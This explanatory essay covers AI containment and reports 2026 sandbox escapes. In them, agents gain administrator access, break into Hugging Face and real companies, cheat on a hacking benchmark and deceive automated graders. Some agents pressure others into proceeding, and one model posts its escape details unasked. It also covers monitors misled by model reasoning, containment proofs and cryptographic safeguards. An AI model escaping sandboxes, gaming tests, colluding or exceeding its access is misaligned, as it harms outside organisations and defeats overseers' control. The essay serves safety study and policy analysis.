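| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the service. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
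| July 4–6 | The agents' traffic crashes the service. OpenAI investigates, blocks the flaws it has found and rebuilds the service. |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents get online again through a different flaw and start a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. An alert about unusual account activity prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
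| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and then tells the public. |

In the blog post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) says the agents began looking for a way out around April. The first attempt that OpenAI describes came on May 8, so his date may refer to the first file. He criticises OpenAI because the team that saw the message board in May did nothing about it. He adds that in July the company rebuilt the service without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents used a publicly known flaw of this kind on July 19.

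The June alert makes the response look worse because the staff who investigated it had already identified the message board, yet eight days later the leaders handling the crash didn't know it existed. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed work. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI took three more days to find out that its agents were involved.

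By then, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They were trying to get a better score on a test called ExploitGym, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

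The agents sometimes persuaded one another. One paused because it judged that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to join in. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering. OpenAI found attempts to deceive the automated graders but little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

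*The AGI Containment Problem* had warned about communication between experiments and about anything an AI could store in one test and read in the next. Both played a part on July 19, when agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

### The email from Claude Mythos Preview

A few months earlier, an Anthropic model had got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page records that the test told the model to get past the sandbox's network restrictions and send the researcher a message. Gold's (2026) CNN report, *What went wrong*, says the model wasn't supposed to be able to send the email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its escape on several public websites.

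The model was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 7, 2026). The sandbox was supposed to let it reach only a few approved services, so it did get past a real barrier. This is good evidence that the model could escape, but no evidence that it would have tried without being told to. The posts show the smaller problem that a model may add harmful steps to a task people have given it.

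### Environments that testers left open

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

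In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The model eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public package repository, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

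Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It has since withdrawn part of that explanation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped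 by luck, since it usually kept attacking when researchers restarted it from earlier points. The open connection therefore explains how the models got online, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there.

Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test, again because someone had misconfigured the environment. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during testing (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, also attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test and says Gemini reportedly took no information.

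Google says Gemini guessed its way into websites it mistook for part of the test, and stopped each time. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, says that Google disclosed the May incident only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company, and that Irregular was also involved in a similar case at Meta.

These announcements are related. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later ones to the issue that Anthropic disclosed in July, and mainly to a single scenario that several developers had used to test their models, in which a made-up company name matched a real domain. However, Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the problem was not limited to one name.

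The exercise in which AISI's testers deliberately allowed internet access belongs in a separate group:

| Case | Intended limit | How the models got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview's email | A few approved services | Defeated it, on instruction |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Software packages only | Defeated it, without instruction |
| Irregular's tests of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models | No internet access | Used a connection left open by mistake |
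| AISI's exercise | Attacks only inside the simulated network | Used the internet access AISI had allowed |

### What isolating the operators would have changed

The argument for isolating operators depends on the assumption that the AI cannot escape through machines. In these cases it could, so the operators' resistance to persuasion hardly mattered. Even if OpenAI's staff had read nothing from the agents, the package service would still have had the same flaws and internet connection.

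Isolation might also have delayed discovery. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts, which the operators of a strict black box would not see. An OpenAI team noticed the message board in May by watching an agent work. The company also had monitors that read agents' reasoning and might have caught the activity sooner, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

Some warnings didn't depend on reading the agents' words. The June alert came from unusual network activity, the July response followed a crash, and the final alert came from unusual account activity. Isolated operators could have received all of these signals, but would probably have found them harder to interpret.

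Access to transcripts also helped little while nobody examined them closely enough. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

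Such cases are hard to find. The first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says that incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary monitors flag most of the legitimate hacking in a hacking test. People therefore need software to read most of the transcripts. But when Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, which is the closest these cases come to an AI persuading its operator.

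None of the developers describes an agent asking an operator for internet access, so the cases don't help settle whether a trained operator would refuse such a request. They don't test air gaps either. If OpenAI's staff had copied the necessary packages into a disconnected network beforehand, the agents could not have used this route.

### Ordinary lapses or a lasting problem

Much of this looks like ordinary bad security, which people know how to fix. Claude got into the companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credentials and failed to act on two warnings. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

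OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that companies should isolate risky tests more strictly, even if engineers have to fly to a data centre and plug in. She also wanted companies to be able to cut a model's network access by hand.

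The more worrying view is that capable agents will keep finding flaws faster than people can fix them. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. After the rebuild in July, the agents found another way out in about two days. Irregular itself warns that existing safeguards may not be enough for stronger models.

The incidents continued after the summer. Green thinks the known incidents "may be just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. He notes that in late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a chatbot outside its environment. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that another internal model had tried to reach the internet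 when its approved connection failed.

Newer models may behave better, but the evidence is mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's unclear what they would do on the real internet.

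The first view fits the misconfigured tests well, since someone could have found the open connection by checking for it. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because even if OpenAI had fixed every flaw it knew about by July 7, the one that agents used the next day would still have been there. But this is mainly a reason to remove connections, because nobody has to find every flaw in a service that the agents can't reach.

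### What the developers changed

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, covering the higher-risk training environments. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym tests, locked away the research model's weights and removed the package service from its sandboxes. It is adding two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure doesn't open a path to the internet. It now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This addresses the June mistake more directly than a stronger sandbox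 would.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company has moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. A program now watches for attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic has also asked outside testers to follow new rules when testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first let the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution, since models given an impossible task often look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts should tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction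 still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas the old wording became false and gave Claude a reason to think the real internet was simulated.

Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and is having people review much more of what models do during its tests. This is the opposite of a black-box design, and it exposes more people to whatever the models write.

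## Whether containment can be guaranteed, and what it costs

The developers that rebuilt their test environments in 2026 promised better barriers but didn't claim they would be perfect. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can guarantee perfect containment, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

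### A program that does harm only if another one stops

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. In a common version of the proof, we suppose that such a program exists and call it Halt. We can then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if Halt outputs "stops", and stops if Halt outputs "runs forever". If we give Contrary its own text, Halt's output is wrong either way, so a Halt that is always right can't exist.

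Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm. They imagine a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that returns "true" if running program *R* on data *D* would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. A controller would block every program that the checker marks as harmful and run all the others. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program *T* and input *I* and does two things:

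1. It runs *T* on *I*.
2. If *T* stops, it harms people.

The first step harms nobody, because *T* only computes and has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when *T* stops:

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true ⇔ *T* stops on *I*.

Anyone who had the checker could use it to solve the halting problem for any *T*. That is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Suppose *T* goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number. HaltHarm is then harmful exactly when the conjecture is false, so a perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture. Running *T* can't replace the checker, because *T* will eventually reach a counterexample if one exists, but no amount of waiting shows that there isn't one.

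Alfonseca and colleagues apply the argument about programs in general to a superintelligent AI by assuming that such an AI can run any program and that at least one of the actions open to it harms people. Judging the AI would then mean judging arbitrary programs. They also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. By the same reasoning, they say, no general test could determine whether a program is superintelligent.

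### What the theorem leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the proof but disputes what follows from it. It argues that developers want to know about one particular system, so they don't need a procedure that works for every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to judge. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subprograms.

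Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They think that an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input, so existing methods could not verify it. Today's agents are some evidence for this, since they write and run their own programs and would be much less useful if they couldn't. But developers can restrict what those programs reach. A program that can't affect anything outside is harmless whatever it computes, and the proof relies on this when it treats *T* as harmless.

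A box that blocks everything needs no checker. It falls short of the paper's definition of containment only because the controller must also let every harmless program run. A cautious checker could instead approve a program only when it has a proof of safety, and block the rest. If the definition of harm were right, this checker would never approve a harmful program, although it would reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might work with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their theorem doesn't require any of those errors to be approvals of harmful programs.

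The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on programs having unlimited time and memory. If a controller cuts off every program after an hour, they all stop. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The other practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to define "harms people" in code, which the proof assumes can be done.

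One of the paper's own examples shows that people can solve particular cases without a general method. Among simple computing machines with a given number of states, the *busy beaver* is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify it for every number of states. In 2021 the best known five-state candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the candidate was the busy beaver. This is a reason to reject the word "impossible", but it gives little reason to expect success with a large neural network, which is vastly more complicated than a five-state machine.

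In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who claim AI can be controlled. He grants that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but says nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable for advanced AI. Where human extinction is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Hardly any engineering meets that standard. As Alfonseca and colleagues observe, people run billions of programs every day without proof that none of them will start a war. That record is less reassuring for a system that, unlike a phone app, might search for a way around its safeguards.

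### Safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits

Security engineers usually ask how many resources an attack would take and how likely they are to notice it, and rarely ask for a guarantee. Vermeer and Heitzenrater applied this approach to superintelligence in a 2025 RAND report, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They hypothesize that even a superintelligent AI has to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that defenders can build on those limits. They hope to delay a hostile AI, make its attempts take more resources and raise the chance of catching it, but they don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

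In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan becomes steadily more capable, from an attacker that finds stored keys to one that discovers new physics, and the defenders add layers of protection in response. They take their keys offline, add shielding against radio signals, switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally turn to the *one-time pad*.

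A one-time pad combines each bit of the message with a random key bit, leaving the message bit alone if the key bit is 0 and flipping it if the key bit is 1. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, AIvan sees 1101. Every four-bit message is consistent with what AIvan sees, because for each one there is exactly one key that would produce 1101. All the keys are equally likely, so for any message *m* and encrypted text *c*,

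P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

However fast AIvan can compute, it can learn only the message's length from the intercepted text. This holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* acknowledges that one-time pads failed in unexpected ways during the Second World War. In one case, Soviet agencies reused some pads, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

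The example fits containment only in part, because AIvan is an eavesdropper, whereas a contained AI writes some of the messages itself. A one-time pad can prevent the AI from learning the release code, but it doesn't make the AI's messages safe to read.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as *side channels*, ways around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion is uncertain, and that an AI which tries it risks exposing itself. Besides multi-party authorisation, they recommend splitting secrets between people. If the release code is 1011, for example, one operator gets four random bits, say 0110, and the other gets 1101, which is the code with its bits flipped wherever the random string has a 1. Each share alone is a random string, so an AI that steals one, or persuades an operator to reveal it, learns nothing about the code. It then has to get the second share from someone else,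 who may report the attempt.

Critics think the report underrates how fast AI could improve and how much there is to defend. Testing safeguards repeatedly takes years, but an AI's abilities might jump in months. Protecting one message is also far easier than protecting every power station, water supply, weapons store and self-driving car that a hostile AI could attack. Human attackers have already defeated several of the listed measures, including air gaps.

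The objection about speed seems right. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took about two days to find a new way out of a service the company had just rebuilt. The objection about scale is serious for defending the whole world, but weaker for a laboratory with one building to seal. Defences around infrastructure have an advantage over a box, because they also work against an AI that nobody boxed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* is more cautious than Vermeer and Heitzenrater. It warns that ordinary security tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

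### Which limits still look firm

The arithmetic of the one-time pad doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The security of most other encryption depends on the belief that certain problems take too long to solve. In late 2026, AI systems overturned one belief of this general kind and weakened another.

The first concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The question is whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying them all takes 2ⁿ attempts. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which dates from 1999, was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), grows roughly like 2 to the power of

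*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

For large enough *n*, this is smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c*. Anthropic published a refutation of its own, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of it with 14 million output tokens and no human input.

Neither result helps anyone break a code today. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent in the formula still equals *n* at 65,536 variables and falls to half of *n* only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a 78-digit number. With the constants included, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard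 practical method.

Fortnow also points out that the algorithm doesn't help with many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is true of ciphers. If finding a 128-bit key becomes a 3-SAT problem with 20,000 variables, even an algorithm that cut the exponent to a tenth would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps, while guessing the key takes at most 2¹²⁸ tries.

Still, researchers had built many results on the hypothesis over 27 years before a model refuted it without help. If developers rely on an unproved assumption to contain an AI, the AI may be better than they are at refuting it.

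The best-known unproved assumption is that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check have no efficient solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026), Fortnow writes that he believes it and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A commenter questioned his confidence, arguing that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months. An efficient algorithm showing that P = NP would break most cryptography. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that any particular cipher is safe. Fortnow notes that programs could still solve the cases people care about perfectly well.

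Anthropic's November results are closer to encryption that people use. They concern lattice problems, the basis of two US standards meant to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. An internal model found a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on *structured* lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time. Structured lattices have regularities that make encryption faster. Because the attack is quasi-polynomial, making the problem bigger adds much less security than people had thought. When *n* doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, an attack that takes 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps goes from about 2¹⁰² steps to 2²⁰⁵, while a quasi-polynomial attack that takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps goes only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹.

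CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack doesn't break either standard. Against both, it needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) agrees that lattice cryptography remains unbroken. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the work poses no real-world risk to today's security. But CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon. It recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

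The panel still wants organisations to move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI have joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast switch.

| Safeguard | What it rests on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Proved mathematics | Unchanged |
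| A secret split between people | Proved mathematics | Unchanged |
| A cap on the number of bits sent | Proved mathematics | Unchanged |
| Shielding against radio signals | Well-tested physics | Unchanged |
| Encryption with structured lattices | Unproved hardness | Standards not broken, but a new quantum attack may improve |
| Encryption with unstructured lattices | Unproved hardness | Somewhat better supported, according to CIRG |

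The new attack matters for the proposal to run an AI under homomorphic encryption because the faster schemes mostly use structured lattices. A developer worried about the attack might use unstructured ones instead, which would make an already very slow method slower.

The proofs in the first three rows cover only idealised safeguards. In practice, someone can copy a pad, and both holders of a split secret can make the same mistake. A cap on bits limits how much an AI can send, but not the harm a short message can do. The proved safeguards can also be impractical. Encrypting a terabyte of data a day with a one-time pad takes a terabyte of fresh key a day, which someone has to carry to both ends. In an air-gapped laboratory, that would probably mean more removable drives.

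### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment measures by the burden they place on developers. A *light* measure, such as an off-switch within easy reach, takes about as much work as writing and using a software library. A *medium* measure noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop. A *heavy* measure severely limits the AI's performance, development or usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions.

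By these definitions, most designs backed by mathematical arguments are heavy, including the yes-or-no oracle, BoMAI's sealed room and homomorphic encryption. An air gap is harder to classify because it might be a medium burden for a team that works on mathematics and a heavy one for a company that sells an online assistant. Babcock and colleagues saw heavy designs as a "gold standard" that competitive projects would probably find too burdensome. They wanted more work on lighter measures, arranged in layers so that an AI that got through one would set off an alarm before it got through the next.

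They thought AI research in 2016 needed only light containment and was unlikely to adopt more. They expected light containment to be too little for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves. But each day of heavy containment would also set back the developer of such a system more, because the AI could otherwise be speeding up the developer's research.

Containment also limits an AI's usefulness more for some tasks than for others. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof that a computer could check, so an isolated AI could have delivered much of the result's value through a narrow channel. But Anthropic's researchers also worked with Claude to make the paper easier to follow, which strict isolation would have prevented. An AI that books travel or repairs a company's software can't do its job without access to other systems.

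### Owners who open the box themselves

If isolation is expensive, an AI's owners have a reason to end it even if the AI never sends its operators a message. They may want the profits from connecting the AI or fear that a rival will connect one first. They may also decide the AI is safe after watching it behave well for a year. A government that is losing a war might connect an AI it still distrusts.

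Suppose connecting an AI would earn its owner an extra $2 billion a year, with a 1% chance per year of a disaster. The owner can lose no more than the company is worth, say $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year, less than it gains. If the disaster would cost everyone else $5 trillion, their expected loss is $50 billion a year. The figures are invented, but a gap like this would give even a rational owner a reason to take a risk that is bad for the world. Laws that made owners pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap, though no company could pay for the largest disasters.

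One careful owner is not enough, either. If ten developers have comparable systems, and each has a 10% chance per year of running one without isolation, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

In 2026, companies normally sell AI by connecting it to the world. OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Even the sandboxed agents that broke into Hugging Face had a link to a package service. These systems are not the superintelligence that the containment papers describe, and their owners judged them safe enough to connect. But a developer who wanted to isolate its next model would have to give up a business that depends on connecting its models to the world.

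Developers have accepted some delays for the sake of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These decisions are evidence that competition does not always override safety. Still, a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than permanent isolation, and Amodei opposes a general pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei also called for laws that would bind every frontier developer, which would address competitive pressure more directly than one company's restraint.

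Some defenders of oracle research answer that they never expected isolation to last. They want one careful project to have the only oracle for a short time, perhaps six months, and to use its answers to make the world safer before anyone else has one. This is more realistic than containing every powerful AI indefinitely, but the project must be at least six months ahead of its rivals and must know what to do with the answers before that lead runs out.
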